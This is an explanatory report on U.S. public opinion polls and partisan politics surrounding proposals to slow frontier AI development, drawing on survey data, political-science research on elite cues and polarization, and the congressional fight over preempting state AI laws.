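Frontier AI, like recombinant DNA research in 1974, has few actors. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and their data centers are much harder to hide than He Jiankui's experiment was. But followers catch up within months, and the leaders have far more to lose than Berg's colleagues did in 1974, when there was hardly a biotechnology industry to object.

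The designers of a slowdown can give it a defined endpoint. Amodei's proposed wait would end after 60 to 90 days for each model, unless an agency extended it. The superintelligence statement, like the germline declaration, makes the endpoint depend on a consensus that nobody is responsible for certifying.

The NIH could restrain researchers by withholding grants, but no single funder has that power over AI companies, which raise money from investors and customers around the world. The closest equivalent is limiting the supply of advanced chips, which depends on a few firms, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Controls on chip sales could slow a company or country without its consent, but they would do little about chips it already has.

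## What surveys show about party differences over the pace of AI

A federal law to slow AI would almost certainly need support from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Polls in 2026 found that most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, though Democrats were more worried. The measured gap between the parties depends heavily on what pollsters ask. Nearly all polls that report results by party are American, but one large experiment on AI regulation covers seven countries.

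### Too fast, about right or too slow

AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump dismissed the warnings. Sixty-four percent thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 percent called the speed "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

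The majority among Republicans is small. The margin of error is 2.9 points for all adults and would be about 5 points for Republicans if they made up a third of the sample, so this poll alone can't rule out an even split among them. But the polling company YouGov (2026) had already found a Republican majority in May, and it found another in July in a survey of 1,559 adult citizens. The table also includes a February result from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

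| Poll, 2026 | "Too fast," all | Democrats | Republicans | No view | "Too fast," among people with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | not given | not given | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 77% | 68% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 68% | 56% | 11% | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 76% | 54% | 1% | 65% |

YouGov's figure fell by eight points between May and July, but not among people who expressed a view, so Americans probably didn't become calmer about AI that summer. They didn't become more alarmed either, at least on this question, even though OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face four days before the July poll began.

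The gap between the parties was 9 points in May, 12 in July and 22 in September. Democrats gave almost the same answer in May and September, while the Republican figure was 14 points lower in September. Republicans may have become less worried after Trump rejected a slowdown, but the lower figure could also come from differences in how AP-NORC and YouGov recruit people and word their questions. A new YouGov poll that repeated the May question would be much better evidence.

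### A gap in degree and opposite majorities

A gap of about 20 points between the parties can occur whether their majorities agree or disagree. In AP-NORC's poll, most Democrats and most Republicans give the same answer, but the Democratic majority is larger. On other questions, the two majorities disagree. When Fox News (2026) asked voters on May 15–18 whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, about six in ten Democrats preferred coordinating and about six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

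The last two columns show how much knowing people's party helps in guessing their answers. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the first gives how often a guess would be right if it were always the group's most common answer. The second gives how often it would be right if it were the most common answer in each person's party.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Right without party | Right with party |
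|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 65% | 65% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI (2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points | 50% | 60% |
| Climate change is a major threat (2022) | 78% | 23% | 55 points | 51% | 78% |

Knowing someone's party doesn't help predict whether they think AI is moving too fast, because "too fast" is the most likely answer regardless of party. Party helps a little in predicting views on international coordination and a great deal in predicting views on climate change, based on a 2022 Pew survey for the climate figures. By this measure, Americans are hardly divided by party on the pace of AI.

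The climate question is about danger, so a question about AI's dangers makes a fairer comparison. On September 18–21, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans described AI's risks as very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is less than half the climate gap. Someone who stops short of "very serious" may still be worried, so the gap also doesn't clearly show that most Democrats and most Republicans hold opposite views.

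When Democrats and Republicans differ over AI, it is mostly on issues that already divided them. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries such as China, and Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

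Regulation is an exception to the usual pattern. The advocacy group Demand Progress polled 2,257 likely voters on November 24–25, 2025. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 71 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had the same main worry about regulating AI. On regulating business in general, 65 percent of Democrats had one worry and 61 percent of Republicans had the opposite one. Advocacy groups choose their questions with a purpose, but a more neutral survey had a similar result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20 and found that 65 percent, including majorities in both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

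### When caution has a price

In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters conducted September 15–16, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans said they prioritized safety over innovation.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reported that 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to follow independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," while 9 percent were opposed. If Republicans make up three in ten adults, at least 53 percent of them must have supported the requirement. That minimum assumes that all 14 percent of adults who didn't support it were Republicans.

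Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The combined 77 percent is well above the 64 percent who answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll the same month. Much of the difference may come from Quinnipiac offering two cautious options, one of which included a reason for caution.

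Support for caution drops when it could mean that China develops AI faster. Politico's May poll, reported in *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), asked people whether they would rather make AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, or develop it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, with 42 percent choosing each option. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety.

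Mentioning China does not by itself have this effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group favored caution. The people Fox surveyed could choose caution and still hope that America would stay ahead, which Politico's question did not allow.

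In September, Politico again asked about falling behind other countries on AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 percent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to put a high priority on keeping the lead.

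These comparisons are only suggestive, because the polls also differ in timing, sample and number of options. To properly measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to randomly split one sample and give each half a different version of the question. Still, people who think a 60-day waiting period would leave America ahead could honestly cite Quinnipiac's 86 percent, and those who think it would give China the lead could just as honestly cite Politico's even split.

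Ordinary differences in question wording also affect the results. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup (2026) found that only 39 percent thought AI does more harm than good, but it asked about society in general and let people answer that the harm and good were equal, which 52 percent did.

### How party views have changed

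Pew has repeatedly asked people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew (2025). By 2025 the gap had closed, with 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats mainly concerned.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes the most detailed record of the change, a daily survey. Since April 18, 2024, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones has paid 11 Americans a day to say how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." He converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3 and publishes the data automatically. By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

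Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 daily estimates and 0.46 in the last 30, but Jones estimates that it rose until about April 2025, then fell more than twice as fast as it had risen. Average Republican support passed Democratic support in December 2024 and has remained higher since.

Republicans had just won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and Jones suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power in Washington. Jones also mentions two alternative explanations, that AI's growing commercialization appealed to Republicans or that Elon Musk's growing association with it worried Democrats.

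Pew's results fit the hypothesis that party differences depend on who holds power. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, but not in Trump's first year back. Trust in regulators followed a similar pattern. Mahoning Matters reported that in a March 2025 Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A year later, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) described Democrats' greater doubts about government regulation as a reversal.

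But all this evidence covers only one change of president, and Musk's role in politics grew at the same time. If Jones is right, a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election should raise Democrats' support for AI relative to Republicans'.

The daily series has other limits. Jones recruits people from an online platform that pays them to take surveys, and they don't perfectly represent the country. The statement also doesn't mention speed. Jones concludes that rapid progress has "not yet" made Americans want a pause, but someone can support further AI development and still want it to slow down. Many people evidently do, since average support was still positive in May, when 71 percent told YouGov that AI was moving too fast.

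Republican opinion may also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reported that 54 percent of Republicans viewed AI favorably on October 1–5, up from 47 percent in September, when the news was full of the industry's warnings. The figure had been 55 percent in December 2025, so the warnings may have caused a brief dip, or the September sample may have been unusual.

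### Which party people trust on AI

Polls differ on which party Americans trust more to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans led by two points in a New York Times/Siena poll. AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led, and the lead was within the margin of error. A few weeks later, a Navigator poll had Democrats ahead by nine points. A Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters in April had Democrats ahead by five (Fox News, 2026).

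NBC News surveyed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 and found that they doubted both parties, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Republicans led by one point.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or unsure | Democrats' share of those who chose a party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | about 61% | 49% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | about 3% | 53% |
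| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | about 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | about 56% | 52% |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

Much of the disagreement among the polls comes from the answer options they offered. Nearly all voters in Fox's poll picked a party, but when pollsters make it easy to choose neither, about half of Americans avoid picking one. In four of the five polls, people who chose a party were split almost evenly. The exception is the poll by Navigator, a project aligned with Democrats, which asked people to compare Democrats with "Trump and Republicans." Trump's handling of AI is unpopular, so including his name probably reduced support for Republicans.

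Many Democrats and Republicans have doubts about their own party on AI. Only about half in each party told AP-NORC that their own party would do better on AI, and about three in ten in each trusted neither. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy. Most of the rest, 42 percent, were unsure.

Voters may not have thought much about the subject. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey in which 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. The survey was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose campaign for Congress the AI industry had opposed, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to make AI look unimportant. Navigator also found that only 20 percent of Americans trusted neither party on immigration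 or were unsure, less than half the figure for AI. Opinions held this weakly could still become party positions.

### Divisions other than party

Age sometimes divides Americans more than party does. In the February–March survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 45 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years. The age gap was three times as large, with 53 percent of adults under 30 expecting a negative effect, compared with 32 percent of those 65 and over.

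The pattern varies by question. In January, Fox News found that voters 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too quickly. In September, AP-NORC found that younger people were more concerned than older people about the speed of AI development. Younger people may have changed their minds during the year, which would fit the steeper decline in support that Jones found among them, or they may be more relaxed about using AI than about what companies will build next.

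The best international evidence comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants compared pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features independently, in what is called a conjoint experiment, to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

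People chose proposals that favored safety about 56 percent of the time and those that favored innovation about 44 percent. This 12-point difference was roughly four times as large as the effect of either of the proposals' other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in Brazil, South Africa and especially India. People in China also leaned toward safety, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

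People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no clear difference to how much they cared.

That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep AI out of party politics, but it may not hold in the United States. Left and right are not the same as party, and Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so a partisan split among them could disappear in the seven-country average. Averages can hide such splits even within one country. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans as a whole had no clear preference between national and international regulation. The voters Fox surveyed were also almost evenly divided on working with other countries, 51 percent to 49 percent, because most Democrats took one side and most Republicans took the other.

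People in the experiment also didn't have to accept that another country might take the lead, the condition that split Trump's voters in Politico's polls. The preference for safety was weaker among well-educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, the group from which most legislators come.

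## How a shared worry becomes a party dispute

In 2026 most Democrats and most Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, but agreement like this can disappear, as it did on global warming. In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans, even though the scientific evidence had grown stronger.

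Political scientists describe a typical sequence. At first, people don't associate a new issue with either party, and they answer pollsters from general impressions. Then well-known politicians take opposing sides. Some of their supporters adopt their view, and others reject an idea because the other party's leaders hold it. Once a position shows which side someone is on, people judge new facts by whether they fit their side's position, and more evidence no longer brings the parties together. Political leaders have begun to take sides on AI, but it isn't clear how many voters have followed them.

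### Elite cues

An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other leader that shows followers which side their group is on. Much of the theory comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that most people have no fixed opinion on most policies. They hear arguments from politicians and the media, accept those that don't clash with their loyalties, and tell a pollster whatever comes to mind first. People who follow politics closely hear more of the arguments and more easily notice which ones come from the other side.

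If Zaller is right, attentive people in both parties should agree most when their leaders agree and differ most when their leaders divide. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders of both parties backed the war, attentive liberals and conservatives both supported it more than people who paid little attention to politics. By 1970 the leaders had split, and the most attentive liberals and conservatives had split too.

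Even a small number of followers can open a large gap. Suppose that 65 percent of each party thinks AI is moving too fast. Democratic leaders then say that it is, Republican leaders say that it isn't, and a share *c* of each party's supporters adopts its leaders' view:

Democrats: 65% + *c* × 35%

Republicans: 65% − *c* × 65%

The gap between the parties equals *c*. AP-NORC's 22-point gap in September could therefore arise if only 22 percent of supporters followed their leaders, although other causes could produce it too. If *c* rose above 23 percent, most Republicans would no longer say that AI was moving too fast. *c* would have to be higher to end a larger initial majority. If 86 percent of each party held a view, as 86 percent of all adults did on safety standards in Quinnipiac's poll, *c* would have to reach 42 percent before one party lost its majority for that view.

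People are more likely to rely on leaders when an issue is complex or they know little about it, according to research reviewed in *Who Gets to Come In?* (Afzal and Omosun, 2025). AI is complex, and voters ranked it last among 13 issues in a September survey, so many probably haven't studied it.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong party cues can be in *Party over Policy* (2003). Liberal and conservative students read about a proposed welfare program. One version was extremely generous, paying a family with one child about $800 a month and offering many other benefits. The other was extremely strict and paid $250. When Cohen didn't mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous program and conservatives the strict one.

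Other students also read that one party in Congress strongly supported the program and the other opposed it. The program's contents then hardly affected whether these students supported it. Liberals supported the strict program if Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one if Republicans did.

In the last of Cohen's four studies, the party's position changed what the students assumed about the program's facts and its moral meaning, which suggested that they weren't simply obeying their party. They also denied that their party had influenced them, but expected it to influence others, especially their opponents.

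Party cues seem to be weaker in ordinary news. PoliSciData summarizes a 2025 study by Skytte, who took 70 real articles about political proposals, removed the party cues from one copy of each, and showed the articles to 12,177 Americans. The cues had mostly modest effects. Tappin and McKay (2026) note in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information...* that the influence of party cues varies dramatically with the context. Cohen's experiments are therefore better evidence of what cues can do than of what they usually do. But the effect of a single article may understate the effect of years of coverage.

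Cues from the other party can also shift people's views. Ma and Miles (2025) told people which parties supported or opposed a hypothetical trade agreement. Support fell when a person's own party opposed it, and also when the other party backed it. An early working paper, *Affect or Ideology*, finds that people who feel much colder toward the other party than toward their own react more strongly against the other party's cues. Affective polarization could therefore create disagreement over AI policy where none existed.

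Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three experiments in which people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists or campaign donors had influenced its position. This is relevant to the AI debate because each side accuses the other of serving companies' interests.

### Nanotechnology

People can also split without hearing from any politician. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most had heard little or nothing about it.

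Kahan's team measured people's values instead of their party, and compared those who favored authority and individual responsibility with those who favored equality and collective action. Among participants told almost nothing about nanotechnology, about 61 percent of both groups thought its benefits would outweigh its risks. Other participants first read one paragraph about possible benefits and one about possible risks. Among these readers, the researchers estimated that 86 percent of the first group but only 23 percent of the second thought the benefits were greater.

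Everyone had read the same balanced text, but each group apparently gave more weight to the half that suited its outlook. Kahan calls this tendency to form factual beliefs that fit one's group's values cultural cognition. If people respond to information about AI the same way, explaining AI to the public could produce disagreement.

Yet nanotechnology never became a major party dispute, perhaps because no prominent politician had a reason to campaign on it or because its effects were too hard to see. The experiment is good evidence that balanced information can divide people, but the later history suggests that such division isn't enough to create a lasting political conflict.

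### Climate change

George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised as a presidential candidate in 1988 to fight the greenhouse effect. Over the next two decades, the most famous advocate of action on climate change became Al Gore, a Democratic vice president who lost the 2000 presidential election and then made a film about it. Republican leaders gave mixed signals for a long time. Their 2008 presidential candidate, John McCain, supported limits on emissions. But when the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, by 219 votes to 212, only eight Republicans voted for it.

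*Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, analyzed more than 8,000 news stories and found that Democratic politicians' messages about climate change were more common than Republican ones. Ordinary Republicans heard Democrats warn about the climate long before their own leaders consistently denied the problem. Many accounts blame Republican doubts about climate change on organized campaigns by skeptics, some with fossil-fuel money, but Merkley and Stecula think this explanation is incomplete.

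In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula compared this coverage with a measure of climate skepticism from nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. An experiment with 3,000 Americans supported the idea that Republicans were partly reacting against Democratic leaders.

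The polling evidence alone can't prove this. Democrats may have talked more about climate change when they were proposing laws, and Republicans may have disliked those laws. In 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found evidence for this explanation. In one experiment, 55 percent of Republicans accepted a statement about human-caused warming when the proposed solution relied on the free market, compared with 22 percent when it relied on regulation.

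Either explanation would make it harder to slow AI by law. If Republicans react against Democratic leaders, Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could make them less worried about superintelligence. If they react against regulation, a Republican sponsor might not help much, because a law that slows AI is regulation whoever proposes it. Climate change isn't a perfect precedent, though. The costs of climate policy fell heavily on particular industries and regions, and most of the harms of climate change seemed distant, while many people already use AI every day.

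### COVID-19

The same process took about two decades with climate change but only weeks with COVID-19. In February 2020 President Trump accused Democrats of politicizing the virus, and in April, when federal health officials recommended masks, he said he wouldn't wear one. By autumn 2021, surveys by the health research group KFF found that about nine in ten Democrats but about six in ten Republicans had received a vaccine.

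Merkley and colleagues reported in 2020 that no member of Canada's parliament, from any party, had downplayed the pandemic on Twitter in its early months. Supporters of different parties also took similar precautions. Canada differed from the United States in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a frightening new problem doesn't have to divide people by party if their leaders agree about it.

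Leaders can't always undo a partisan division. Trump's government had paid to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, but when he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed.

Party leaders may be better placed than their opponents to persuade their own supporters. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which people read misinformation about a new vaccine, and some then read a correction attributed to Democratic or Republican leaders. The correction made the vaccine seem less harmful only when it came from the reader's own party, and the effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Even an accurate warning about an AI accident might therefore do little to persuade Republicans if it came from a Democratic senator.

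### How state AI bills acquired party labels

American state legislatures passed AI laws before most voters had heard of ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied four debates between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 state legislators. Sixty-five percent thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans.

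The votes depended on which older political dispute a bill resembled. In 2019 Idaho legislators considered a bill about software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, but some legislators disputed that racial bias was a problem. The Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept a rule that made the software's data public. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the revised bill unanimously.

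In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans opposed an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race, though the amendment had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurance software passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. But the next year, some Republicans voted for a stricter Colorado bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition software by police and schools. Six academics had supported the restrictions, and the software's developers found few allies.

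Business interests also had an influence, alongside party competition. The strongest outside supporter of Idaho's bill was a trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened. Jacobson and colleagues argue that such industries can persuade Republicans to regulate AI. This could happen again if AI companies begin to compete with more established businesses.

The legislators agreed less about how to regulate. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some early cooperation was a "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats saw weak rules as a first step and Republicans saw them as a way to avoid stronger ones. Polls about pace could hide a similar disagreement, since a Republican and a Democrat can both say that AI is moving too fast but want very different responses.

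The evidence is early and limited. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and the survey ended in early 2022. All four debates ended in laws, so the evidence leaves out bills that party conflict killed.

### The moratorium experiment

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports an experiment from the 2024 election campaign that tested how people react when news about AI involves a party. The researchers recruited nearly 1,500 Democrats, 1,500 Republicans and 1,500 independents. Some read that Democratic candidates were using AI to make fictional videos of their opponents behaving badly. Others read the same text about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing.

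The researchers then asked whether all work on powerful AI systems, and all use of them, should stop at once and stay banned for now. The table combines the control groups' answers with the estimated effects. The figures for independents also use their overall average.

| Support for stopping AI, June 2024 | Read nothing | Read about Republican deception | Read about Democratic deception |
|---|---|---|---|
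| Democrats | 28% | 40% | 35% |
| Independents | about 34% | about 38% | about 37% |
| Republicans | 39% | 39% | 44% |

Only the increases among Democrats were statistically reliable, and they occurred whichever party was responsible. Republicans started out more willing to stop AI, so the news about Republican deception almost closed the gap between the parties. A simple theory of polarization would predict the opposite. The result also shows how recently the parties' positions changed, since Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI's pace.

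Partisanship probably still had a small effect. Both Democrats and Republicans were 5 points more likely to support stopping AI when the other party had used it deceptively. Neither difference is reliable alone, but by a rough calculation, the combined difference of 5 points has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Answers to another question fit that interpretation. On a seven-point scale from safety to innovation in AI regulation, news of Republican deception moved Democrats 0.28 points toward safety and Republicans 0.27 points toward innovation. Jungherr and colleagues list the Republican shift as a move toward safety, which contradicts their description of the scale, so that result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

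Participants in the experiment learned which party had misused AI but not which party wanted to stop AI development, so it didn't test elite cues in Cohen's sense. Someone could read about a Republican's fake video and become angry at AI without learning what any Republican leader thinks about its pace. A closer test would attribute the moratorium to Trump, Sanders or nobody.

### Other experiments on AI

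Few if any published experiments have made that comparison. Toscano and Stone (2026) came close in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which showed American voters real statements about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, and 44 percent agreed with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, that AI works against the working man. Only 35 percent agreed with David Sacks on removing red tape so that American companies can win, and 32 percent with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. The survey came from the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption of state AI laws, but hiding the names at least kept voters from simply choosing a side. The survey doesn't show how Republicans would react if they knew that Hawley and Sacks disagreed.

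Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on politicizing AI, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They presented competing political narratives about AI's economic effects to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions. Surprisingly, they also made people less likely to take political action, measured partly by signatures on real online petitions, and reduced support for the most extreme petitions.

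Battiston and colleagues conclude that AI may not follow the pattern of earlier economic shocks, because its effects are so uncertain. They think this uncertainty helps explain why politicians have hesitated to make AI a major issue. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that every political message about AI will polarize people. It is weaker evidence about what happens when voters hear the same leaders repeat a message for years. It also dealt with jobs, and fear of losing control of AI may affect people differently.

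Voters can also come to see AI companies' products as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 percent less persuasive. If politicians convince voters that a company's AI favors the other side, voters may also distrust what that company says about safety, though the experiment didn't measure this.

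Evidence from Germany is only correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens, like American Democrats, were more likely than other parties' supporters to favor moderating what AI produces. This matched what leaders of those parties said, but voters may have held these views first and chosen a party that shared them. Views about content moderation also may not predict views about pace.

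### Predictions for AI

Writers on AI safety forums have warned for some time that AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change did. They often predict that Republicans will come to favor rapid development and Democrats will favor caution. Some writers fear that if one party rejects AI safety as a whole, no lasting policy will be possible. They also cite gun control, which became much more partisan after activists took over the National Rifle Association in 1977 and shifted its focus from marksmanship to gun rights.

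One version of the prediction is economic. AI threatens the jobs of educated office workers, many of whom vote for Democrats, while business owners save on wages and manual workers get cheap legal and medical advice, so the existing parties would have opposite interests in AI. The early evidence doesn't fit this well, since Toscano and Stone found that voters with college degrees were much less worried than others about losing their jobs to AI. That could change quickly if AI begins to replace many office workers.

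*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study of 6,056 people in the United States and Canada, which have different party systems, argues that politicization will depend on whom people expect AI to help or harm. A commentary from Caltech raises the possibility that Republicans will promote AI as a substitute for immigrant workers, as a party in Quebec has already proposed doing with robots. Republicans who dislike AI companies might support AI for that purpose. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that opinions on how to respond to AI already align with party preferences.

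Others doubt that AI will become a party issue in its own right. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects AI politics to be "about politics, not AI." On this view, voters will encounter AI mainly through familiar arguments about jobs, prices or children, and persuading a politician like Sanders to talk about AI safety isn't necessarily a victory. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate change gives another reason to doubt that it is.

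Differences between workers can also look like differences between parties. In early 2026, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans frequently used AI at work, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). The gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, and it reversed after also controlling for occupation and industry. Age and occupation could also matter more than party for views about AI's pace, although using AI isn't the same as wanting it to advance quickly.

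These predictions can both come true. Occupation might divide people first, and the parties could then compete for each group until opinions line up with party. In March Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, wrote that Trump's order against state AI laws had made the political divisions clearer, but that few leaders were taking a strong stand. If leaders do, several observations would help show whether voters are following them:

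| What to check | If people follow party leaders | If work, education or age matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a leader's name to an AI proposal | Support changes by party | Support changes little |
| Democrats and Republicans who follow politics closely | They disagree more than other voters | They disagree about as much as other voters |
| People of similar age, education and occupation | A party gap remains | The party gap mostly disappears |
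| Opinion after a leader changes position | Followers soon change too | Opinion changes little |

No single row would be conclusive, because a leader may change position in response to voters who already have, and some people choose a party for its policies. Repeated surveys of the same people would help, because they can distinguish Republicans who change their minds about AI from people who stop calling themselves Republicans.

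In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), a study due to finish in November, participants think about their economic or cultural identity before answering questions about AI policy and dividing $100 among four organizations. The results should show whether AI divides people differently depending on which identity they have in mind. They won't settle how a shared worry becomes a party dispute, because the study doesn't vary leaders' positions, and with 600 to 800 participants it can reliably detect only fairly large differences between the identity groups.

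The test in the first row would need only about 800 Republicans to detect a 10-point effect of Trump's name on their support for a waiting period. Half of them would see the proposal with his name and half without it. By comparison, Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 voters.

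## Parties, campaign money and Congress

Party leaders can block a policy that most of their voters would accept. But so far, votes in Congress on AI have not split by party, and a party that controlled the government has not gotten its way on AI. The opposite should be true if party conflict were the main reason the United States hasn't decided how fast AI should advance. This evidence is indirect because neither chamber has yet voted on slowing AI. The closest votes were on preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws.

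### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Only Republicans voted for it, but the bill was mostly about taxes and spending, so the vote is poor evidence of what they thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she had.

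On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. IAPP reported that Democrats uniformly opposed it, while Republicans who defended states' rights or distrusted big technology companies clashed with those who wanted as little regulation as possible. The bill's budget procedure required only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so they could have kept the moratorium without Democratic votes if they had agreed among themselves.

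Senators agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed, but told reporters it would "absolutely" come back, according to The Dispatch. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast the lone vote to keep it, argued that China was accelerating while a patchwork of state laws put "a little bit of water in our gas tank."

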